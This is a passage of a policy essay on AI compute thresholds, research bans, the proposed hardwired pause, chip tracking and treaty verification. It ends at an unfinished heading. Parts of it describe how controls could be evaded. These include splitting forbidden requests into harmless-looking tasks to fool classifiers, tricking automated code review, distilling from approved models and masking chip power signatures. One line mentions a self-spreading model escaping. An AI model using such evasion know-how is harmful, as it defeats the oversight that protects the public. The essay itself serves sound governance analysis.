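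Regulators' compute totals can leave out some of the computation used to develop a model. When a developer distils a model, regulators typically count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher. They may also leave out the compute used to run models that write training data or grade answers. Epoch AI estimates that synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 accounted for about a quarter of its pre-training compute. The AI Act counts such data generation, but the 2023 American executive order did not. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, which doesn't obviously include running a teacher that only writes examples.

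People can also improve a model's performance after training. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls such improvements "non-model gains". One technique for using more computation on each answer let a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only four billion parameters perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Sixteen H100s could in principle generate 800,000 tokens a second with such a small model, so the cluster limit would hardly restrict the technique.

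Software tools can add further abilities. Google's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Once the design of such a system is public, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues also cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute would have. However, only a few governments and companies hold the most sensitive data.

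Arguably, the underlying model still determines how far such methods can go. Big Sleep and many of the other striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier, and the small models that caught up did so on benchmarks. Goemans and colleagues accept that the most capable models remain the most important to govern, but they worry more that cheaper models will let many more people reach a dangerous level of capability. That worry seems especially relevant to a ban on training, because people would keep using the existing models for years and learning to get more out of them. Nobody knows how much they would gain, and a FLOP count would not measure it.

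A training threshold would also be awkward to apply to models that keep learning while in use. Most current models don't, because new learning tends to erase old skills. If developers solved this problem, inspectors would have to decide where one training run ended and the next began, or add up the compute used in small updates for as long as the model was in use.

A completely different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would not hold up well if such an approach succeeded. They also note that people learn from much less data than today's models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods are possible.

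### Changing the threshold by law

Most existing laws can tolerate a rough measure because their thresholds only select models for closer attention. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was then the most suitable measure for selecting them. A threshold that catches a harmless model creates some unnecessary work for its developer, but a ban that uses the wrong number either stops harmless research or permits the model it was meant to prevent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the move from larger pre-training runs to longer reasoning threatens to undermine even the milder laws just as they are emerging.

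The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is somewhat flexible, because it only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities. The legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* lets the European Commission designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law.

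The European Commission has been slow to update the threshold. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but in April the Commission still had not committed to one. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months. The amendments that took effect in July did not suspend or defer the existing duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

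One compute threshold cannot both single out the leading developers and keep a fixed capability under control. As budgets grow, more models pass the threshold, and if tens of models pass it, regulators would naturally raise it to concentrate on the most advanced ones. But better algorithms bring the capabilities that first caused concern below the threshold, so a limit meant to control those capabilities has to be lowered. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 takes less than 4 × 10^23 in 2026.

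Two American state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, and neither caps training. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Starting by January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but the legislature would have to make any change.

Governments could write a falling threshold for a ban into the law from the beginning, so that they would not have to negotiate each reduction. If the ban started at 10^24 FLOP and fell by 3× a year, it would reach the draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years. At 10× a year, it would take two. But the right rate is hard to choose. If the schedule assumes 3× and the true rate is 10×, the threshold is 37 times too high after three years. If those rates are reversed, it is 37 times lower than necessary,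 and the law bans a great deal of harmless work. Regular tests of newly trained small models could reveal such errors, but governments would still have to agree on the correction.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal from an online forum, would replace a fixed limit with one that rises in steps. Each January, a regulator would raise the maximum size of a training run. Models submitted by the end of June would be tested in the same round, and the regulator would approve the safe ones at the end of December. If no model passed, the next increase would have to wait. This would give safety researchers time to study each generation of models, but the author accepts that it does not regulate algorithmic progress at small scales. The author would trust regulators to control compute but not to recognise an important new algorithm.

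The plan would also let anyone train, without oversight, models of a size from two or three generations back. With yearly steps and algorithmic progress of 10× a year, a developer could use the latest methods to train a model of a size that the regulator had approved two years earlier. An equally capable model would have taken 100 times as much compute at the time of the tests.

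## Can the fall in costs itself be slowed?

All these forecasts depend on researchers and chip companies carrying on much as before. Some supporters of a ban reply that they don't have to. Chips get cheaper because companies spend billions on designing better ones, and training needs less computation because companies pay thousands of people to make it more efficient. A society that saw dangerous AI coming within reach of home computers could, they argue, stop both kinds of work long before it had to choose between catastrophe and total surveillance. It could use the time to design computers that keep their owners' data private but won't run dangerous programs.

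Slowing research on algorithms would gain the most time, but it is harder than slowing hardware progress because the research doesn't depend on a few factories. Take the model in the worked example, which needs 10^27 FLOP today. If algorithms stopped improving and price-performance kept growing by 37 percent a year, it would take about 36 years before a single chip at the price of today's H100 could train the model in a year. If hardware progress slowed to 6 percent a year, as Rahman assumes it would under a treaty, it would take more than 190 years. But if algorithms kept improving 3× a year, a single H100 would be enough after little more than ten years, even if chips never improved.

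Sceptics object that governments have not even managed to ban large data centres, so they are unlikely to stop research around the world. Supporters concede that success would require a strong stigma against AI development, like the one against nuclear weapons, and that progress would resume if the stigma faded. The two sides also disagree about where progress comes from. If progress takes industrial investment, governments can stop most of it by stopping a few companies, but if a few theorists working alone could find a much more efficient approach, governments would have to restrict what people may study and publish.

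### How much compute does the research need?

If algorithmic research needs large clusters, a limit on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the limit. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked for evidence of this in 36 pre-training innovations used in the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and their direct predecessors. For each innovation, he calculated the total FLOP used to train the models in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware.

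Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on eight GPUs whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Sixteen H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed could repeat them all in under two hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no computation because they are faster ways to do a mathematically identical calculation, so checking them didn't require training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for dividing the memory needed for training among many chips, was tested on the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

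Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, or to the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half. The MIRI draft would allow clusters of 16 H100s without monitoring. Aaron Scher, the draft's first author, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s (Scher 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*).

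A cap might hold back future research more than these figures suggest. Among innovations that took significant computation, the FLOP used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Across the whole list, the speed of the hardware used roughly doubled each year. If this continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and the typical one that takes significant computation will use about 10^24 FLOP. The study also leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, and everything that closed companies kept secret. However, researchers may have used so much computation because they had it. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that need little computation to test.

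Barnett counts a small refinement and the Transformer as one innovation each, although their effects differ enormously. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate innovations that help at every scale from those that help mainly in large models. They tested several on small versions of GPT-2. Three that help at every scale together saved a factor of about 3.5 in compute, while those that depend on scale gave no benefit or made the small models worse. Henry Josephson, a member of the team, estimates that the largest scale-dependent advances save a factor of 10 to 50 or more. They account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, according to Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*

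That percentage depends on how one adds up gains that multiply each other. If one innovation yields a 50-fold gain and the rest together yield a 3.5-fold gain, the large one accounts for about three-quarters of the total on a logarithmic scale. The team's largest experimental model also had only 165 million parameters, so the team's classification of the big advances rests mostly on other people's papers. However, Gundlach and colleagues also found in their experiments that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

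An innovation that helps mainly at large scale can still be discovered at small scale. The Transformer is the most important example on Josephson's list, and its inventors showed a saving of at least 20-fold with a translation model that took only 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. A strict cap on compute would not have prevented that experiment, though it might have prevented anyone from learning how much the idea mattered for much larger models.

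A cap would probably slow research most at the stage of choosing among ideas. Experienced developers report that many methods look good in small experiments and then disappoint in large ones. Small experiments can also miss a method's value. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed to offer little when its inventor tested it on small models in 2019, but it became important as models grew. The researcher Tom Davidson replies that experts can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed although few groups can afford the largest runs. But Josephson points out that "small" at a leading company now means dozens or hundreds of H100s. Under the MIRI draft, clusters of that size would all be in monitored sites.

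In November 2026, Anthropic postponed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, while continuing smaller-scale research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that research to make up some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A cap on compute would probably slow algorithmic progress considerably, but on this evidence it would not stop it.

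### How much would a ban on research achieve?

The MIRI draft therefore restricts research directly. It defines the methods used to create frontier models to include network designs, training algorithms, ways of selecting and generating data, and ways of dividing work among chips. It would make some research illegal and allow other research to continue under supervision. Monitored training runs could use only approved techniques, so someone who secretly discovered a better method could not openly use it on a large cluster.

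Scher informally estimates that such a law would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Most people and companies obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would acquire a stigma. The research also depends on fairly few people, probably tens of thousands. Scher calls the estimate speculative and says it depends on whether people believe the law will be enforced.

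If the pace of progress were proportional to research effort, cutting effort to a tenth would make the time to every deadline ten times longer. More generally, suppose that the logarithm of efficiency grows at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ*, where *E* is the share of research effort that remains. The pace is then proportional to effort if *λ* is 1, and to the square root of effort if *λ* is 0.5. For both values, the table estimates the time before one unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s could train the 10^27 FLOP model in a year. The main figures assume progress of 3× a year before any cut in effort, and those in brackets assume 10×.

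| Effort that remains | If progress is proportional to effort | If progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 7.8 years (3.7) | 7.8 years (3.7) |
| 10 percent | 78 years (37) | 25 years (12) |
| 1 percent | 780 years (370) | 78 years (37) |

Progress probably wouldn't fall in proportion to the number of researchers. When thousands of people work on the same problems, many duplicate each other's work, so losing nine out of ten researchers should reduce progress by less than nine-tenths. The remaining researchers wouldn't be a random sample either, because a law deters law-abiding people first, while a government with a secret programme could choose the best experts and give them everything they need. Progress can also depend on a single paper, so it might slow very little if the remaining tenth produced the next Transformer.

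There are also reasons to think the fall in costs could be slowed. Researchers working in secret couldn't publish, recruit openly or learn from competitors' products, and would have few chips for experiments. Past progress also came while research spending was rising quickly. If good ideas get harder to find, a small and constant effort would produce less and less each year.

Nobody has measured *λ* for AI research under a ban, and the historical data come from a period when the number of researchers and their compute grew together. The square root seems a more reasonable starting point than proportionality, but it is still a guess. If it is right, cutting research to a tenth would make the limit last about three times as long, which is more than any plausible change to the cluster limit would achieve. The slowdown would start only when the law took effect, so it would not cover methods that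 companies had already discovered and kept secret. A leak of those methods could give an evader several months of progress at once.

### Why the number of chips matters too

A research ban would leave the chip industry free to keep expanding. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this would affect an agreement in which two rival powers both pause. It assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. In the model, compute doubles every six months even during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement can do research twice as fast as it could have a year earlier.

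In Gan's main example, one country starts six months behind the other. If the trailing country breaks the agreement on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.7 months, so the leader has much less time to notice and respond. More monitoring could compensate, but at some point it costs more than the agreement is worth to the parties. In the example, this happens after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. Gan chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data, but the mechanism is plausible. The effect would largely disappear if the agreement also stopped the stock of chips from growing.

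The extra chips could also cause problems after the pause. In a similar model, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a developer can use them to make up some of the lost time once the pause ends. An early pause still reduces overall risk in its main scenario, but one that starts more than about 13 months into an 18-month burst of rapid progress increases it.

### The hardwired pause

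In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from universities including Berkeley, Stanford and Oxford published a plan for what they call a hardwired pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which could run existing models but would be practically useless for training new ones. The older chips would remain under supervision until the new ones replaced them. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the plan, described a pause of perhaps ten years in an interview with Nautilus.

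When a model answers a question, the chips pass numbers forward through weights that stay fixed. In training, they also work backwards from each error, calculate a correction for every weight and store the result. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that frontier training also takes tens of thousands of chips that can communicate as one system. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for training, and could also block any model that had not passed a safety review.

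The most restrictive design builds the weights of one approved model permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but few customers want one because a better model usually appears within months. A pause would remove this drawback, according to an essay in Mint by Holliday and two of his co-authors, the economist Barry Eichengreen and the statistician William Fithian. Companies could then keep selling AI services, possibly more efficiently.

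It is unclear how reliably a chip can be made to prevent training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and suggests that they would take one to four years. Some existing chips sold for inference can be repurposed for training with little effort, so manufacturers would have to deliberately make future ones bad at it. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) describes further training of a model on a phone. The phone's AI chip did calculations with the model's fixed weights, while the ordinary processor trained a small set of additional weights. This is far from building a frontier model, but it shows that a chip made for inference can do part of the work of training when another processor does the rest.

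Inference-only chips could also help someone covertly train a model on other hardware. Even if the chips ran only approved models, they could generate examples for distillation, and a smaller hidden cluster of older chips could train on those examples. People could also still get more out of existing models by using more computation for each answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes extra inference for a model's users from extra inference that a laboratory uses to train the next model. The hardwired pause would mainly restrict the second.

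### Could the pause last ten years?

The case for a long pause relies on the fact that frontier training takes a lot of hardware. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Someone who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else. The Mint essay accepts that nobody may ever detect a small model trained on one computer. It says the pause could last ten years or longer, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

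The claim's plausibility depends on that condition. If the computation needed falls by a factor *g* each year, an evader repeating Astra's training in the same time needs 100,000 / *g*^10 chips after ten years. The evader would need about 10,000 chips if *g* is 1.26, 900 if *g* is 1.6, 100 if *g* is 2, and only two if *g* is 3. A model that takes ten times as much compute as Astra would need ten times as many chips, which is still only 17 at 3× a year. The pause can therefore last a decade only if progress slows to about 1.6× or 2× a year, well below the central estimate of 10× for followers.

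A slowdown of that size is conceivable. If progress follows the square root of effort, a research ban that left a tenth of the effort would cut annual progress from 10× to about 2.1×, or from 3× to about 1.4×. The chip policy would help by keeping most experiments small. But new chips alone would not make the pause last, because better algorithms would keep reducing the number of old chips an evader had to hide.

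The plan also depends on finding the old chips. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, an opinion piece in Fortune, David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher and another co-author, says that governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 percent of them (Krueger 2026). Fithian is optimistic because chips are expensive business equipment, so their owners keep records of them and declare them to the tax authorities.

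This works less well for already smuggled chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that they made up about 3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, thirty times the share that Krueger thinks governments would miss. Some dealers in China may have kept good records, and China's police could ask for them, but the 99.9 percent figure depends on a great deal of help from Beijing. Even 0.1 percent of the 2025 stock would be 20,000 H100-equivalents. One evader would be unlikely to hold them all, but a small fraction might be enough after some years of better algorithms.

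Holliday says the plan assumes both the United States and China want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so. He thinks political will may be the hardest part. Neither government had agreed to slow AI through regulation by the time of the interview. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) reports that Chinese researchers have also resisted the American companies' recent calls for a slowdown and prefer targeted safeguards. Without China's agreement, controls on lithography machines and other equipment might still slow its chip industry, but China would be much harder to stop if it were determined to continue than if it were willing to pause.

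AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that governments could use a simpler rule until the new chips arrived, requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference. Krueger's earlier and much more drastic proposal, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, would remove AI chips and the factories that make them. That would leave an evader with much less compute, but it would also deprive everyone else of the AI services that the hardwired pause is designed to preserve.

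### What if AI does the research?

All these measures assume that AI research needs many skilled people, which is becoming less true. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter claiming that the companies were close to fully automating AI research and development. Scher thinks that by the time an international agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it.

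A law that removed 95 percent of human researchers would have little effect if AI made each remaining researcher twenty times as productive. AI systems are also easy to copy, the threat of prison doesn't deter them, and they don't have to be recruited from known companies. A covert project today needs both experts and chips, but once a model can do the experts' work, the project will need only chips and a copy of the model.

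The point at which a halt begins therefore matters a great deal. *AI breakout time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing models speed up work on their successors, so going from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous capability will take less time than going from 60 to 80. If a halt permitted more capable models, anyone evading it would have less progress left to make and better AI tools to help.

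A shortage of compute might still slow automated researchers. They would need to test their ideas, and a covert project with a few hundred chips would have to split those chips between running the AI researchers and running their experiments. Josephson argues that the benefits of the most valuable advances appear only at large scale. If so, even brilliant AI researchers would struggle to identify those advances on a small cluster. If theory and small experiments are enough, they could make fast progress even with few chips. Experts disagree about which is true, and AI companies have not published the evidence that would settle it.

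Governments could try to keep models that are good at AI research from existing or spreading. One of Scher's examples is a rule that would limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and cap the model's score on tests of AI research. But developers can't yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and programming is one of AI's most valuable uses. Such a rule would also come too late for models that people have already downloaded.

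The hardwired pause has the same gap. Holliday is right that AI systems couldn't use inference-only chips to train their own successors. But users could still run an approved model that is good at research on those chips for years to invent better algorithms, unless someone monitored their requests. Someone evading the pause could then try those algorithms on hidden training chips. A pause would be much safer in this respect if it began before models could do such research, and by the end of 2026 it may already be late for that.

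### What would it cost to restrict science?

A ban on AI research would delay useful AI along with dangerous AI. Barnett accepts this and thinks safer development is worth the delay. Whether it is depends on how likely a catastrophe would be without a ban, which is the main thing people disagree about. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone will accept the loss of far more medical and economic progress than someone who thinks the risk is very small.

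The harm would also extend beyond frontier AI, because it is hard to tell in advance which research is dangerous. The Transformer's inventors were working on translation between English, French and German. A law against research on general-purpose AI might well have allowed their experiments in 2017, and a law broad enough to forbid them would have covered much of computer science. Nuclear controls have a similar gap, since physicists can generally develop new lasers without interference, even though a good enough one might someday make uranium enrichment cheap.

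Scher warns that governments could use research restrictions as a pretext for political repression, or suppress legitimate work because they wrote the rules badly. Inspectors who review experiments would learn commercial secrets. The restrictions might also have to last for decades, so later governments would inherit these powers and might use them for other purposes.

Changing the hardware would interfere less with what people may think and publish, but scientists who train models of proteins or the weather would lose access to suitable new chips. The Mint essay suggests internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training chips for declared and transparent work. It also warns that, because nobody could legally train a competing frontier model, the companies whose models were approved would become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

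If algorithms kept improving, the restrictions might eventually have to reach ordinary computers. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggests that a world close to that point would redesign phone and laptop chips so that they couldn't train AI. One reader was horrified by the idea of a computer that restricts what its owner can do with it. Supporters of such designs reply that phones and game consoles already run only software their manufacturers have approved, and that few people mind. But people who do mind can currently buy an unrestricted computer, and a worldwide rule might take that choice away.

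A narrower ban would apply only to large, organised efforts. It would stop companies from employing thousands of people to make training more efficient, but a student could still publish a clever idea. This would avoid most of the damage that a complete ban would do to science, and probably most of the policing. It would also gain less time, and how much less depends on whether the next large advance requires a company's resources or could come from someone working alone.

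## How intrusive would monitoring have to become?

If algorithmic progress slows but does not stop, governments have to look for smaller and smaller clusters. They would start with large data centres, then search for small clusters, supervise researchers, and perhaps check what people ask dangerous models to do. The last step would be to monitor personal computers.

### What forces monitoring to widen

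In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversal | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Possible | Developers learn to fool chip monitoring; AI companies gain too much political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody credibly threatens to punish violations |
| Difficult | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new ones; developers learn to train across many small clusters; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
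| Almost impossible | Algorithms keep improving; a new approach needs far less training compute; someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; a model that can spread by itself escapes |

Monitoring would be much easier to widen than to narrow, because governments can't undo algorithmic progress. Once researchers find an algorithm that makes a cluster of 100 chips dangerous, clusters of that size stay dangerous, even if a government later changes its inspection policy.

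Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help someone build a harmful successor. Governments that adopted this definition might have to monitor inference well before any model could cause a catastrophe directly.

### Large data centres

Monitoring has three parts: finding existing chips, tracking new ones, and checking how the owners use them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most attention had gone to checking use. They expect these checks to keep working as limits fall. Inspectors in a monitored data centre watch every chip, so the number needed for a violation matters less. If the inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut to the whole site. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also stop the permitted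 AI services running there.

Large sites are also fairly easy to find. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. It may cover only 2,000 square metres, and very few buildings of that size have such equipment. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their detection limit on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the two researchers cannot rule out that a determined state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

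At this stage, the burden falls mainly on cloud companies, AI developers and their large customers. American export controls already impose some of it. Under a rule the Commerce Department released in November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power, which is about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers are also expected to keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). These checks identify the customer but not what the customer computes, and 750 H100s is nearly fifty times the MIRI draft's cluster limit.

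### Small clusters

Smaller clusters are much harder to find. The table uses the earlier example of a dangerous model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, and shows when a cluster of each size could train it in a year.

| H100-equivalents | Time until dangerous at 3× a year (at 10×) | Power | Visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.9 years (0.9) | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers |
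| 1,000 | 4.0 years (1.9) | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 6.1 years (2.9) | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Electricity records do not help much at the bottom of the table. There are between 10,000 and 30,000 known data centres above 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use a similar amount of power.

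Investigators would have to rely on sales records, building permits, informants and intelligence work. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced more than three-quarters of the world's AI chips to an owner, but has located sites holding only 15 percent of them. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so governments could find more. Still, perhaps a million chips have no known owner. The search would affect universities, small companies and anyone whose building resembles a small data centre.

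Barnett suggests avoiding some of this intrusion by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power instead. The chips would then stay in large buildings that inspectors already know about. Small buyers would be less free to own the hardware, but governments would have fewer places to search later.

New chips could also report where they are. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained his team's comparison of the methods to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?* Only physical inspections and timed signals met the team's standards. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after *t* seconds shows that the chip is no farther away than

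*d* = *ct* / 2

where *c* is about 300,000 kilometres a second. A chip in Beijing, roughly 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, cannot answer a server in Singapore in less than 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but can make it seem closer only by getting another machine to answer in its place. Feldgoise's team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none of them did physical inspections find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

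The American chip industry's trade association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia is a member, but its representatives privately told a congressman that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The congressman co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

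A chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might serve a local business or a company working for someone in China. A treaty would also need to cover chips that people already own, and Scher and colleagues note that the owners could refuse to install new software. Location checks can produce good leads about smuggling, but enforcing a ban would require more certainty.

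### Researchers and their code

Restrictions on research would require governments to watch people as well as machines. Scher catalogues 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden research, or to make it less likely:

| Group | Examples | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects (8 methods) | Rewards for whistleblowers; interviews; search warrants; sting operations | The American securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 | A secret state project may be hard to penetrate |
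| Watching declared organisations (12) | AI review of code; resident auditors; monitoring software on work computers | Full-time inspectors have worked at every American nuclear power plant since 1978 | Researchers may keep some of their work out of view |
| Checking declared chips (5) | Review of training code and data; classification of workloads | Cloud companies look for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Hidden chips escape the check |
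| Stopping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading (3) | Better security for algorithms; limits on models that can do AI research | American law classifies nuclear weapon designs by default | An algorithmic secret may be short enough to remember |

Monitored training runs would be allowed to use only approved techniques, so reviewing their code could also expose research done elsewhere. An unfamiliar method in the code would reveal a covert team, unless the team could do all its training in secret.

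Governments could fairly quickly introduce whistleblower rewards, employee interviews and signed statements by employees. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways of finding covert projects. Some other precedents are less encouraging. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has used this right. The CIA requires its staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable.

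For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated review. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment records and report to inspectors only that a file contains a forbidden training method, without showing them the rest. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the system had access to all the code and records and that nobody had tricked it. They would also have to rely on it to identify which methods are new.

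The burden of monitoring depends on how broadly governments define the relevant group. Scher's figure of tens of thousands of researchers would rise to tens of millions of people if the group included every software engineer. Researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. As AI systems take over more of the research, governments would have to monitor those systems too, though this raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

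### Inference on dangerous models

Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to watch even the small clusters that can run it. Barnett describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could look for forbidden activities, such as weapons development or AI research, or make sure chips run only approved models.

AI companies already use automatic classifiers to detect forbidden requests to their models. Scher thinks it would be easy to add AI research to the forbidden requests, but hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the classifiers cover everything. Users could also disguise their requests, for example by dividing a forbidden project into hundreds of tasks that look like ordinary programming.

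Monitoring would bring many innocent people under suspicion. If users had a billion harmless conversations a day and a classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, human reviewers would receive 100,000 innocent conversations daily. Some would contain medical questions, legal problems or business plans. More accurate classifiers would reduce the number, but setting them to flag conversations more readily would increase it.

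If chips could run only approved models, no one would need to read users' conversations. But someone would have to decide which models were safe enough, and no current test can prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. The chips would also have to identify the model they were running. The nearest precedent is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which Scher says has a poor record.

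### Can technology make monitoring less intrusive?

Many researchers hope that chips could prove which computations they had run without revealing the owner's data. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that report how much computation they have performed, which other chips they have been used with and where they are. Encrypted connections could limit how many chips work together. Under offline licensing, a chip would stop working properly unless its owner regularly renewed its licence.

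One design puts a separate, tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip. The processor encrypts and signs the data leaving the chip and counts the chip's operations. If approved work accounts for all the operations the chip could have performed, the chip had no capacity left for a forbidden training run. If someone breaks into the processor, it destroys its secret keys.

Inspectors could also check a developer's records by repeating part of the work. The developer would save regular snapshots of the model during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, rerun them and compare the results. If a fraction *f* of the intervals is false and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance that they miss every false one is

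(1 − *f*)^*n*

If the records for 1 percent of intervals are false, checking 300 intervals at random leaves about a 5 percent chance of missing the fraud. An automated system could do the checking in a sealed facility and report only whether the records matched. But the checks would cover only computation the developer has declared.

A more independent check would measure a chip's physical behaviour. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training, inference and other work. Some of the recordings included training hidden within supposed inference. Such sensors would not need to read the user's data or rely on the owner's software, though the owner might try to disguise the current pattern.

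Cryptography could offer stronger guarantees. A chip owner could publish a mathematical proof that a calculation followed certain rules, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the private data. But producing the proof takes a lot of extra computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reviews this overhead for inference, limited further training and small-scale training, all of which are far smaller than a frontier training run.

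None of these methods was ready to enforce a treaty by the end of 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that proofs of training still need research and development, and that nobody has built a prototype of a system that requires several parties to authorise a training run jointly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which argues for a global "pause button" for AI training, also accepts that some of its mechanisms are not ready to deploy, especially those that change the hardware. The methods may also have to work on chips owned by a government with excellent engineers and years to study them. Location checks are the closest to widespread use, but they reveal the least about what a chip is doing.

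### Why better inspections can create more resistance

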